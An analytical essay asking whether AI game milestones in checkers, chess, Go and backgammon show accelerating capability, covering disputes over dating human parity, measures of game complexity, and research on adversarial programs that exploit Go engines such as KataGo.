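# Whether AI capability milestones show accelerating growth in task complexity

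## The argument from milestones

An AI capability milestone is a dated event in which an AI system first reaches a stated level on a stated task. The best-known milestones come from board games, and three are usually cited together. In 1994 the program Chinook took the man-machine world title in checkers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. By the common measures, chess is more complex than checkers, and Go is far more complex than chess. Some readers therefore take the sequence as evidence that AI capability is growing faster and faster.

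The list was circulating before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. *Tic-Tac-Toe, 1952; Checkers, 1994; Chess, 1997; Go, 2016* (The Bellman, 2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, reported AlphaGo's win over the European champion Fan Hui. Two minutes after it appeared, another user asked what came next "up the complexity ladder".

The milestones in checkers, chess and Go give an impression of acceleration because the increase in complexity from chess to Go is much larger than the increase from checkers to chess. In a blog post, Irpan (2016) put the number of possible positions at up to 10^20 for checkers, about 10^43 for chess and about 10^170 for Go. The dates alone do not suggest acceleration, since chess followed checkers by three years and Go followed chess by nineteen.

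AlphaGo's success added to the impression of acceleration because it came sooner than experts had expected. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go, a remark that Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* cited after AlphaGo's success. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go programs had stagnated around strong amateur level for years, and experts in computer games expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. An early arrival shows that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but not that the pace was rising, since a steady pace would also surprise people who expected a slower one.

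### Powers of ten and logarithmic scales

Most of the argument relies on very large numbers, and whether their growth appears to accelerate can depend on the chart's scale. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and the logarithm of 10^43 is 43. Equal distances represent equal differences on an ordinary scale but equal ratios on a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 100 is therefore as long as the step from 100 to 1,000, because each is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

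*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), for example, compares the number of possible boards in chess and Go after each player has made one move. Chess has 400, because White has 20 opening moves and Black has 20 replies. Go has about 130,000, because the first stone can go on any of 361 points and the second on any of the remaining 360. If a bar chart with an ordinary scale shows the Go figure as a bar one metre tall, the chess bar is about three millimetres tall. On a logarithmic scale, the Go value is 5.1 and the chess value is 2.6, so the chess bar is about half as tall as the Go bar.

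Both charts are correct, but each can mislead. The ordinary scale flattens everything except the largest value, so almost any series of growing exponents seems to jump suddenly at the end. The logarithmic scale makes large gaps look small. A reader who sees 43 for chess and 170 for Go may conclude that Go is about four times as complex, when the ratio between the two counts is 10^127. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year appears as a curve that keeps getting steeper on the ordinary scale and as a straight line on the logarithmic one.

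### The argument in four premises

The numbered argument below is a reconstruction. A search found no published statement of all four premises. Writers who use the sequence tend to assert one or two of them and leave the rest unstated.

1. Each event dates human parity on a task. Human parity means performance equal to a named human standard, here the best human players.
2. A complexity measure ranks the tasks by difficulty.
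3. The highest complexity at which AI has reached human parity so far tracks AI capability. The value of this record at each date makes up the record series.
4. The record has grown at a rising rate.

Therefore, AI capability is accelerating.

The events in Premise 1 were not all alike. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* recounts, for example, that Chinook won its title when its opponent, Marion Tinsley, withdrew after six drawn games.

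Popular accounts usually take premise 2 for granted. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* describes Go as "so much more complex" than chess that it seemed the last bastion of human creativity and strategic thinking. Irpan comes closest to stating the premise outright. He compares the position counts for checkers, chess, Go and backgammon with the order in which programs beat the best players, and observes that the pattern fits the hypothesis that more positions mean more difficulty. He then rejects that hypothesis, arguing that the raw number of positions is not what makes a game hard for a program.

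Premise 3 turns a fact about games into a claim about AI. The reasoning behind it is old. Allen (2018), in *Mastering Games with AI*, argues that if greater intelligence makes a player better at winning, then a machine that beats a human must have greater intelligence, "at least at playing that game". Because of that qualification, the inference does not support any claim about capability in general. A broader inference would face the objection in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) that fairly simple programs now play chess better than any human, so playing such games well evidently does not require general intelligence.

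Writers put numbers on Premise 4 less often than on any other premise. The programmer Jeff Atwood came close to doing so after the Lee Sedol match. In Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, he marvelled that within twenty years computers had gone from barely beating the best humans at chess, with a "problem space" he put at 10^50, to beating them decisively at Go, with 10^170. That growth is striking, but Atwood did not claim that its rate had gone up, and his two figures could not have shown this because they give only the average rate over one interval.

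The conclusion also follows only if "tracks" means that capability keeps pace with the complexity figure closely enough that a rising rate in one means a rising rate in the other. Suppose instead that capability goes up by one unit each time the record multiplies by ten. If the record multiplied by ten every year, capability would rise by one unit every year, which is not acceleration. Ranking games by how capable a program they require does not rule this out, because a ranking shows the order of the games but not the distances between them.

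### Three claims about growth

Discussions of AI milestones often conflate three claims: that task complexity has grown, that it has grown exponentially, and that its growth rate has risen. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs more evidence. Three hypothetical sequences of milestones show the difference.

| How the record grows | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
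|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount added each decade | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| The same factor applied each decade | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| A rising factor applied each decade | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

All three records grow. This is the easiest of the claims to establish, because a record cannot fall and any success at a more complex game raises it, however long that success took. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) makes a claim of this kind when it observes that researchers have taken on increasingly complex games since Deep Blue, which is hardly in dispute.

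A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in equal periods of time. The middle row grows this way, so its logarithms (1, 2, 3 and 4) lie on a straight line. In the bottom row the factor rises from ten to a hundred and then to a thousand, so the logarithms (1, 2, 4 and 7) form a line that bends upwards. The growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude per decade, rises only in this row.

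Many people would call the middle row accelerating too, and in one sense they would be right, because the record gains 90 in the first decade, 900 in the second and 9,000 in the third. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that predictions of explosive growth in machine intelligence rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth, and he distinguishes relative from absolute growth. Relative growth is percentage change, so going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4, while absolute growth is the difference, so going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 3. Thorstad points out that exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense.

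Acceleration in the absolute sense can amount to very little. The computer scientist Edward Felten gave an example in a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially. Each year's interest is a little larger than the last, so the balance accelerates in absolute terms, yet the owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". If premise 4 means only this kind of acceleration, it may be true but almost uninformative. An argument meant to show that AI progress is speeding up in a way that should change anyone's expectations needs the pattern in the bottom row.

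### Who uses the sequence, and for what

The sequence appears most often in popular timelines. TIME marked AlphaGo's victory with a short history of machines mastering board games. It began with backgammon, in which a program called BKG 9.8 beat the world champion in 1979, and continued through checkers and chess. BKG 9.8's creator attributed the win to luck, and most versions of the list leave it out. New Atlas, a technology news site, described how developers moved on to more complex games after chess, and how programs beat human players at both Go and Texas hold 'em poker within a span of twelve months. Timelines like these mostly support the claim that the record has grown. Readers infer acceleration themselves, partly because recent dates cluster at the end.

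Forecasters use the same events more cautiously and often study progress within a single game. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, used chess as a case study in its search for technologies that had suddenly jumped ahead of their previous trend. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since 1951. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman level. A timeline that lists Go only once, in 2016, omits those decades and much of the information about pace.

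Whether milestones are accelerating matters most in the dispute over whether machine intelligence could grow explosively. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that a machine intellectually superior to every human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People who expect such an explosion would welcome accelerating milestones as evidence that it is coming.

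The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a related argument in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He writes that progress "has continued to accelerate in defiance of the doubters" and cites breakthroughs that came sooner than experts expected, such as the mastery of Go and of the quiz show Jeopardy!. Kurzweil does not rank these achievements by complexity, so his argument has no counterpart to premise 2. It rests instead on his "law of accelerating returns", according to which information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. His main chart shows the computing power that a dollar buys from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. This is strong evidence of exponential growth in an input to AI, but the line would have to bend upwards to show that the growth rate has risen. Kurzweil also writes that the world has entered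 "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", but an exponential curve has no such part, since where it seems to steepen depends on how the axes are drawn.

The blog post *Machines take another big step to superintelligence* (Fabius Maximus, 2017) makes a more direct argument from games. It asserts that the advance of machine learning "accelerates", with game-playing software at the leading edge, and lists dated victories in chess from 1976 to 1997, in shogi (Japanese chess) from 2013 to 2016, and in Go in 2017. This is the everyday form of the milestone argument, which draws a conclusion about the rate of progress from a list of dates without measuring that rate. A 2023 conference keynote on the blog of Silverchair, a publishing technology company, similarly cites Go and chess programs, then predicts a "period of hyper-acceleration", which it explains by Kurzweil's law.

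Felten rejects this inference, citing chess programs, whose playing strength rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. He argues that if designing better machines is like chess in this respect, exponential improvement in the inputs will give only linear improvement in the result, and no explosion will follow. He finds the comparison very plausible but does not claim to know that it holds, and he places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

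Defenders of the milestone argument can reply that Felten's evidence comes from one game, while their argument concerns the move from one game to a harder one. Progress could be steady within each game even if the jumps in complexity between games keep getting larger. This reply is fair, but the case for acceleration then depends entirely on the complexity figures and the dates when AI reached the milestone in each game.

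## When a program counts as matching human performance

The first premise of the milestone argument needs a year in which AI reached the level of the best human players at each game. Milestone lists usually take that year from a famous match. A match is only one way of telling who plays better, however, and "as good as the best humans" could reasonably mean any of the following:

- The program beats the reigning champion, or a player of similar standing, in a match.
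- The program's rating passes the highest rating of any human.
- The program wins reliably against the best players under normal conditions or, in a game where strong players mostly draw, hardly ever loses.
- The program holds up against opponents who study it and look for weaknesses.
- The program plays perfectly, so that no opponent can get a better result against it than correct play allows.

A match win is the easiest of these to assign a date to, but luck can decide a short match. If two players were exactly equal and never drew, a given player would still win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one.

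The value of a win also depends on the opponent's skill. In 1962, a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM's Research News called a former Connecticut champion. AI Impacts cites a later account in which Nealey first won that title in 1966. People exaggerated the program's win as they retold the story, and some eventually claimed that computers had solved checkers.

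### Checkers

Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta started the Chinook project in 1989 to build a program that could challenge the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996), in *CHINOOK*, described Tinsley as about as close to perfection as a human can come. He won an exhibition match against the program in December 1990, with one win, no losses and 13 draws. He beat it again in London in 1992, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws.

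The American and English checkers federations did not want a computer to play for the human championship, so Chinook and Tinsley competed for a separate man-machine title. They met again in Boston in August 1994. Silicon Graphics (1994), the computer company that sponsored the match, announced that Chinook now ranked second in the world, and the Deseret News reported that it was unbeaten in 125 games. The company planned for 30 games, although Schaeffer (2019) remembers a 20-game match. After six draws, Tinsley resigned the match and the title because of his health, and doctors diagnosed him with cancer a week later.

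Six draws are weak evidence that Chinook had caught up with Tinsley. In the 1992 match, which Tinsley won, 85% of the games were draws. At that rate, the older version of Chinook would have drawn six games in a row about 37% of the time. Chinook never won a match that they finished. Over all three matches, Tinsley won five games, Chinook won two, and 52 were draws.

Later results are somewhat better evidence. According to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*, Don Lafferty challenged Chinook to 20 games, and they tied with one win each and 18 draws. The tie put Chinook level with Lafferty, but Tinsley had been far stronger than any other human player. TIME noted that Chinook kept its title a year later, so 1995 is a reasonable date if a win by withdrawal is not counted. AI Impacts uses 1994 and claims only that Chinook was by then nearly as good as the best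 player.

In 2007 Schaeffer announced a proof that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly (IEEE Spectrum, 2007). The proof weakly solved the game, so it settles the result from the starting position but not from every position that could arise. Schaeffer's slides at the University of Alberta state that Chinook will therefore never lose. This includes games against opponents who look for weaknesses, because the proof covers every possible opponent. Checkers is the only one of the four games in which a program can, beyond doubt, withstand such opponents.

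A program that never loses is not necessarily the best player by every measure. AI Impacts points out that a weak solution does not provide the best way to exploit an opponent's mistakes. A program could avoid losing to anyone and still win fewer games against ordinary players than a strong human would.

### Chess

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in 1997. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) accepts the result but argues that it does not make Deep Blue the better player overall. It uses Elo ratings to judge that. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them.

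By this measure, programs overtook humans in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. A 51-point lead implies that Rybka would score about 57% in a long series. Its rating was also above the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, the highest human rating up to 2020, so the later rise in human ratings does not change the date.

The weakness in this comparison is that the two ratings come from different lists. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs, while Kasparov earned his rating against people. Comparing the ratings depends on how accurately the two scales are aligned, and an error of about 50 points would erase Rybka's lead. In 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's highest rating and predicts a score of about 98%. No plausible error could erase that lead. Programs therefore became reliably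 better than the best humans between 2006 and 2020, probably well before 2020.

The human standard also changed over time. AI Impacts suspects that the top human rating would be lower if chess programs did not exist, because the best players learn from them. A program that matched the best player of 1997 might not have matched the best player of 2014. For a historical record, it is fairer to compare a program with the best players of its own time, since those were the players it could have faced.

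### Backgammon

Backgammon has the widest gap between the earliest match win and convincing evidence of strength. BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa 7–1 in 1979, but its creator called the win luck, with good reason, since players roll dice on every turn and a weaker player with good rolls can win a short match. Samuel's checkers program had beaten a human in the 1960s, so TIME is wrong to call BKG 9.8 the first program to defeat a human in a board game. A better-supported claim is that it was the first to beat a reigning world champion at a board game. Schaeffer calls Chinook the first program to win a human world championship in any game, which is consistent with that claim if beating a champion and winning a title count as different achievements.

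The usual alternative to BKG 9.8 is TD-Gammon, an IBM backgammon program of the 1990s that improved by playing against itself. It came close to the best human players over many games, which is much better evidence than a single short match. Using TD-Gammon instead moves the milestone more than a decade later, and no single year in the 1990s is the obvious choice.

### Go

AlphaGo's matches took place within two years, each against a stronger opponent than the last. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Fan ranked only 633rd in the world at about that time. Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, said the real achievement would be a win over a top player. He expected Lee Sedol to beat the program in March 2016, but Lee lost. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0.

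AI Impacts dates top human-level play to 2017, based on the May version's three straight wins against Ke Jie and a later version's results against the May version. DeepMind presented the later version in October 2017, after it had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. Given the three straight wins, it is hard to doubt that the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, which means odds better than 11 to 89. The later version's odds against the May version were 89 to 11. If odds multiply along a chain of opponents, as they do in the Elo system, the later version would have beaten Ke Jie more than half the time.

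This calculation assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to another, which is reasonable for ordinary play. Later experience supports the conclusion. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, puts this head start at about 18 points. Shin had asked for two stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", but he thought three would give him the advantage.

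Shin lost the first game to KataGo and won the other two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes this as the first official series win by a human over KataGo under such conditions. Before the match, some analysts had suggested a top player might need six handicap stones, so the gap between KataGo and the best humans may be smaller than many people thought. Shin said he still could not be confident of beating the program consistently with two stones.

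Besides the handicap, the time rules favoured him. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours of basic thinking time per game, while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking. A stronger computer setting or a different time limit might have changed the result. The match is therefore no reason to doubt that Go programs are better than the best humans in even games, but the size of their lead depends on the conditions.

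As in chess, human players have improved by training with programs. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thought even three stones would have been difficult for a human player without the past ten years of learning.

### Go programs against opponents trained to beat them

Results against human professionals don't show how a program would fare against an opponent trained only to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained programs called adversaries in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could consult KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, but they could not see the network's internal settings, and during a game they could only make legal moves.

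The first adversary won 99.9% of its games, but only against KataGo without search, which picks moves without looking ahead. After KataGo was patched with a simple rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched version and obtained a much more dangerous adversary.

The new adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. With a sample that small, the true rate could be roughly 12 percentage points higher or lower. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

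The adversarial programs that beat KataGo won by leading it into blunders that a human would avoid, and they lost to human amateurs. An amateur could beat an adversary that could beat KataGo, which could beat any professional in ordinary play. No rating scale can represent this circle, because it gives each player one number and assumes that the higher-rated player is the favourite. A program's rating describes its results against the usual range of opponents and can hide a serious weakness against an unusual one.

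Humans could repeat the result. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the same method to beat KataGo and four other strong programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The adversary did less well against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

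KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding examples of the weakness to its training. This seemed to work at first. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It won only 7 of 40 games when KataGo examined 100,000.

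In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own adversarial training, of which the May 2024 network had received more than twice as much as the May 2023 network. A newly trained adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network when that network searched 65,536 positions per move. Another defence put the program and its adversary through nine rounds of training in which each learned to beat the other. The last adversary won 42% of its games at the same search setting.

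The third defence replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which the researchers thought might not share the weakness. The vision transformer also had the weakness, and lost 78% of its games to an adversary.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the program trained over nine rounds when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Defending against an adversary the developers already knew about also took few resources compared with finding a new one. But researchers could usually find a slightly different adversary that worked, and none of the defended programs became as hard to trick as a human. Tseng and colleagues found that human players could also carry out several of the new attacks.

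*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that a network combining the two designs reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement, but KataGo's record shows that a low success rate for one adversary guarantees little about the next. A search up to October 2026 found no later study in which a defended Go program withstood newly trained opponents.

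Whether this undermines the Go milestone depends on what a champion should be able to withstand. In the milestone's defence, no human champion has had to face an opponent that had practised unlimited games against a frozen copy of them, and a person who lost once in a strange way would be on guard the next time. But the human expert beat the program under ordinary playing conditions, with no frozen copy to practise against and no computer to help him. A program that loses this way lacks an ability that even amateur players have.

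The fairest reading is that Go programs surpassed the best humans in ordinary play by 2017 but are still easier to trick. Nobody trained an adversary of this kind against Chinook in 1994 or Deep Blue in 1997, and DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not try this on the program that beat Lee Sedol. Wang and colleagues also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Requiring Go programs to withstand such adversaries, while dating checkers and chess by a single match, would compare different achievements.

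### Defensible dates

Reliably outplaying the best humans in ordinary play is closest to what most people mean by matching them, but it is hard to determine the year a program first did so. Match dates are precise and agree closely with the other evidence in Go, but they are badly misleading in backgammon. Perfect play is too high a standard for parity, since no human meets it. The 2007 proof gives the latest possible date for checkers, but Chinook had almost certainly been as good as any living player for years by then.

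The standard for matching human performance affects the date of each milestone and can change their order, which affects any trend drawn through them. The date for checkers can move by one year if a win by withdrawal does not count, and by 13 years if the standard is a proof of perfect play. The date for chess moves by nine years between Deep Blue's match and the rating crossover, and could move by up to 23 if the standard is reliable superiority. For Go, the range is two years in ordinary play, but there is no date if a program must also resist opponents trained to beat it. The date for backgammon moves by 11 to 20 years, depending on which year of the 1990s is used. Checkers comes before chess by match date, but after it if perfect play is the test for checkers alone.

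| Game | Match win | Rating above the best human | Reliable in ordinary play | Resists opponents who look for weaknesses | Perfect play | How far the date can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1994 by withdrawal, or 1995 | After August 1994, when Chinook ranked second | Between 1995 and 2007 | 2007 | 2007 | 1 year, or 13 with the proof |
| Chess | 1997 | 2006 | Between 2006 and 2020 | No comparable test | Not reached | 9 years, or up to 23 |
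| Go | 2015, 2016 or 2017, depending on the opponent | 2017, by inference | 2017 | Not reached by October 2026 | Not reached on the full board | 2 years, or no date yet |
| Backgammon | 1979 | No comparable ratings | 1990s | No comparable test | Not reached | 11 to 20 years |

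## How the complexity of a game is measured, and whether it tracks difficulty

The second premise of the milestone argument is that a complexity measure ranks the games by difficulty. Researchers measure a game's complexity by counting its positions, counting its lines of play, or working out how quickly the work of finding the winner grows as the board gets larger.

### Counting positions

The state-space complexity of a game is the number of legal positions that players can reach from the starting position. Victor Allis, a computer scientist who helped establish this measure, explains it with tic-tac-toe in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994). Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. Crosses go first and the players take turns, so there must be either as many crosses as noughts or one more, which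 leaves 6,046. Play also stops when somebody completes a line, and removing the positions in which play went on after that leaves 5,478.

Chess has too many positions to count this way, so researchers estimate the number. One method is to take a set known to contain every legal position, draw positions from it at random, and multiply the size of the set by the share of drawn positions that are legal. Allis tried this ten times on tic-tac-toe, with a thousand draws each time. His estimates ranged from 4,920 to 5,983 and averaged 5,479, one more than the true number.

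For chess, he calculated an upper bound of 5 × 10^52. Because that bound includes some illegal positions, he assumed the true number was close to 10^50, and he thought other authors' figure of 10^43 was too low. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2024) uses 10^46, and 10^44 is also common. The highest of these estimates is ten million times the lowest.

The possible arrangements of the board are easier to count in Go. Each of its 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements. An exact count in 2016 found that 1.2% of these, or about 2 × 10^170, are legal, so excluding the illegal ones lowers the exponent only from 172 to 170.

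Allis used these numbers to judge whether a computer could solve a game by listing every position and working out the result of each. In 1994 he put the limit of this method at about 10^11 positions, and Hsu puts it at about 10^13 since 2007. Chess and Go have far more positions than either limit. Programs caught up with the best humans at both games while examining only a tiny share of the positions, so the count measures the computation required by a method those programs did not use.

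### Counting lines of play

A game tree starts from a position and branches at every legal move, then at every legal reply, and so on. Suppose a program follows every branch to the same depth. At some depth it has seen enough to prove which player wins, or that the game is a draw. The game-tree complexity is the number of positions at the far ends of that tree, known as its leaves. In an example from Allis, White has 30 legal moves in a chess position, and Black has 20 replies to each, at least one of which is checkmate. Looking two turns ahead settles the matter, so the tree has 30 × 20 = 600 leaves. (A turn here means a move by one player.)

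No one knows how deep the tree would have to be for a whole game of chess, so Allis uses the length of an average tournament game. If players have *b* legal moves on average and a game lasts *d* turns, the tree has about *b*^*d* leaves. For chess he takes 35 moves and 80 turns, which gives 35^80, or roughly 10^123. Go has about 250 moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns, which gives 250^150, or about 10^360. Checkers players have only 2.8 legal moves on average, mostly because the rules force them to capture when they can, so a game of 70 turns gives 2.8^70, or about 10^31.

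A game usually has more lines of play than positions, because players can reach the same position by different sequences of moves. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions, but Allis estimates its tree at 9 × 8 × 7 × ... × 1 = 362,880 leaves. Gomoku, or five-in-a-row, is an exception because the great majority of possible arrangements on its 15-by-15 board have well over a hundred stones, while an average game ends after about 30 moves.

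The estimate depends heavily on the length of a game. Professional Go games average about 211 turns. Using that figure instead of 150 raises the estimate to 250^211, or about 10^506. This adds 146 to the exponent, more than the whole exponent for chess. Estimates for draughts on a 10-by-10 board also vary widely with the assumed game length and number of moves per turn. Allis cautiously assumed four moves per turn over 90 turns and got about 10^54, whereas a later estimate of 8.2 moves over 101 turns gives 10^92.

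Programs do not have to visit every leaf of the game tree. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in checkers and chess programs, abandons a move once it finds a reply that refutes the move. If the program always examines the best moves first, the number of positions it must search falls to about the square root of the game-tree complexity. For chess, this is about 10^62 positions instead of 10^123.

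### Growth with the size of the board

Asymptotic computational complexity describes how the work of finding the winner grows as a game gets larger. It does not apply to ordinary chess, because the board is fixed and the number of positions is finite. In theory, a program could look up the best move for each position in an enormous table. Theorists instead study generalised games on an *n*-by-*n* board and ask how the time needed to find the winner from a given position increases with *n*.

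Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983 and for checkers in 1984. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A problem in this class is complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, so no problem in the class is fundamentally harder. Checkers, chess and Go are therefore equally hard by this measure.

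The longest possible games of chess, checkers and Go grow exponentially with the size of the board, because chess pieces and checkers kings can return to squares they have left, and captures in Go free points for new stones. In Othello, where players turn over each other's discs, and in gomoku, every move fills an empty square, so a game cannot have more moves than the board has squares. This puts both games in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs a great deal of time.

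Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME, and most theorists believe some EXPTIME problems are not in PSPACE. By this measure, generalised Othello is no harder than generalised checkers and probably easier, although ordinary Othello has more positions and a larger game tree than ordinary checkers. The class can also depend on rules that rarely matter in practice. For example, nobody knows which class generalised Go belongs to if players may never repeat an earlier board position.

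### The figures and their origin

The table lists the games by number of positions. The last column gives the number of moves per turn raised to the power of the number of turns, with a note where the usual figure differs.

| Game | Positions | Moves per turn | Turns per game | Game-tree complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10^18 to 10^21 | 2.8 | 70 | 10^31 |
| Backgammon | 10^20 | 250 | 55 | 10^132 (usually given as 10^144) |
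| Othello | 10^28 | 10 | 58 | 10^58 |
| Arimaa | 10^43 | 17,281 | 92 | 10^390 (usually given as 10^402) |
| Chess | 10^43 to 10^50 | 35 | 80 | 10^123 |
| Shogi | 10^71 | 92 | 115 | 10^226 |
| Gomoku | 10^105 | 210 | 30 | 10^70 |
| Go | 10^170 | 250 | 150 | 10^360 (10^506 with 211 turns) |

Most of these numbers come from Allis's 1994 thesis, which gives both counts for checkers, Othello, chess, gomoku and Go. Jaap van den Herik, Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van Rijswijck brought the two measures to a wider audience with their 2002 survey "Games solved: Now and in the future". Hsu still uses the thesis's figures for Othello, gomoku and Go, and adds figures for shogi. The estimates for backgammon and Arimaa came later.

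Some of the copied figures are wrong. Allis puts 3^225, his upper bound for gomoku, at about 10^105, but it is closer to 10^107, which doesn't change the ranking. The error in Hsu's figure for Connect6, a relative of gomoku in which players place two stones per turn, is more serious. His table gives it the same game-tree complexity as gomoku, 10^70, but 46,000 options per turn over 30 turns would give 10^140. That would move Connect6 from below chess to above it.

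The 2002 survey used the number of positions and the size of the game tree to predict which games computers could solve. Heule and Rothkrantz describe its scheme in *Solving games*. Any method should work on a game with few positions and a small tree, and no method should work on a game with many positions and a large tree. If only the number of positions is small, brute force might succeed. If only the tree is small, a program needs knowledge of the game. The milestone argument uses these measures for a purpose they were not meant to serve, because solving a game is a different task from playing it as well as the best humans.

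### Hidden cards and dice

Both players see the whole board in checkers, chess and Go. In card games, many positions look the same to a player because they differ only in cards she cannot see. Game theorists call a group of these positions an information set. The player has to act the same way in every position in the set, so researchers can count either full positions or information sets.

The two counts can differ greatly. At the start of the bidding in bridge, a player sees only her own 13 cards. The other 39 can be distributed among three hands in about 8.4 × 10^16 ways, all of which belong to one information set. When play begins, one player lays her hand face up. Each of the others then knows 26 cards, and the remaining 26 can be divided between the two unseen hands in about 10 million ways.

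Even the number of information sets leaves out much of what makes these games difficult. A poker player who bets only with good cards reveals the strength of her hand to her opponent. She does better with a mixed strategy, in which she decides at random whether to bet, using set probabilities. The right probabilities depend on what the opponent does with other hands, so a program cannot work out the best move in one position without considering the others.

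Solving a two-player game of this kind means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Researchers solved a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes in 2015.

Backgammon has no hidden information, but its dice enlarge the game tree. The figure of 250 moves per turn includes the moves for all 21 possible rolls of two dice, so a player who has already rolled has far fewer to choose from.

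### Games that break the ranking

If complexity determined how hard a game is for machines, programs would have caught up with the best humans in order of complexity, starting with the least complex game.

A game with more positions can be easier for computers. Gomoku has at least 10^55 times as many positions as chess, yet Allis solved it in August 1992, five years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. His program, Victoria, proved that the first player can always win, using 11.9 days of processor time spread over 11 workstations.

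The calculation could be this small because threats limit the opponent's replies. A player who has four in a row with an open end will win on the next turn unless the opponent blocks, so the opponent has only one sensible reply. A series of threats can end in two at once, and the opponent cannot block both. Victoria searched for such series and preferred moves that left few replies. The proof contains only 138,790 positions.

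Game-tree size correctly ranks gomoku, at 10^70, below chess, at 10^123. But neither game-tree size nor the number of positions reflects how much opening rules can affect difficulty. The proof that solved gomoku applies to the game without the opening restrictions that professionals use to make it fair. At renju, the professional version, the best program of the time played like an intermediate to strong club player, even though renju has about the same number of positions as gomoku and a similar game tree.

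Othello has more positions than checkers and a larger game tree, so if either count tracked difficulty, programs should have surpassed the best humans at checkers first. Allis reports that Othello programs had played at the level of the world champion since 1980, when a program called The Moor won a game against the champion. A single game is weak evidence, but by the time of Allis's thesis, rating lists put several Othello programs clearly above every human, while the checkers program Chinook had not yet taken the title.

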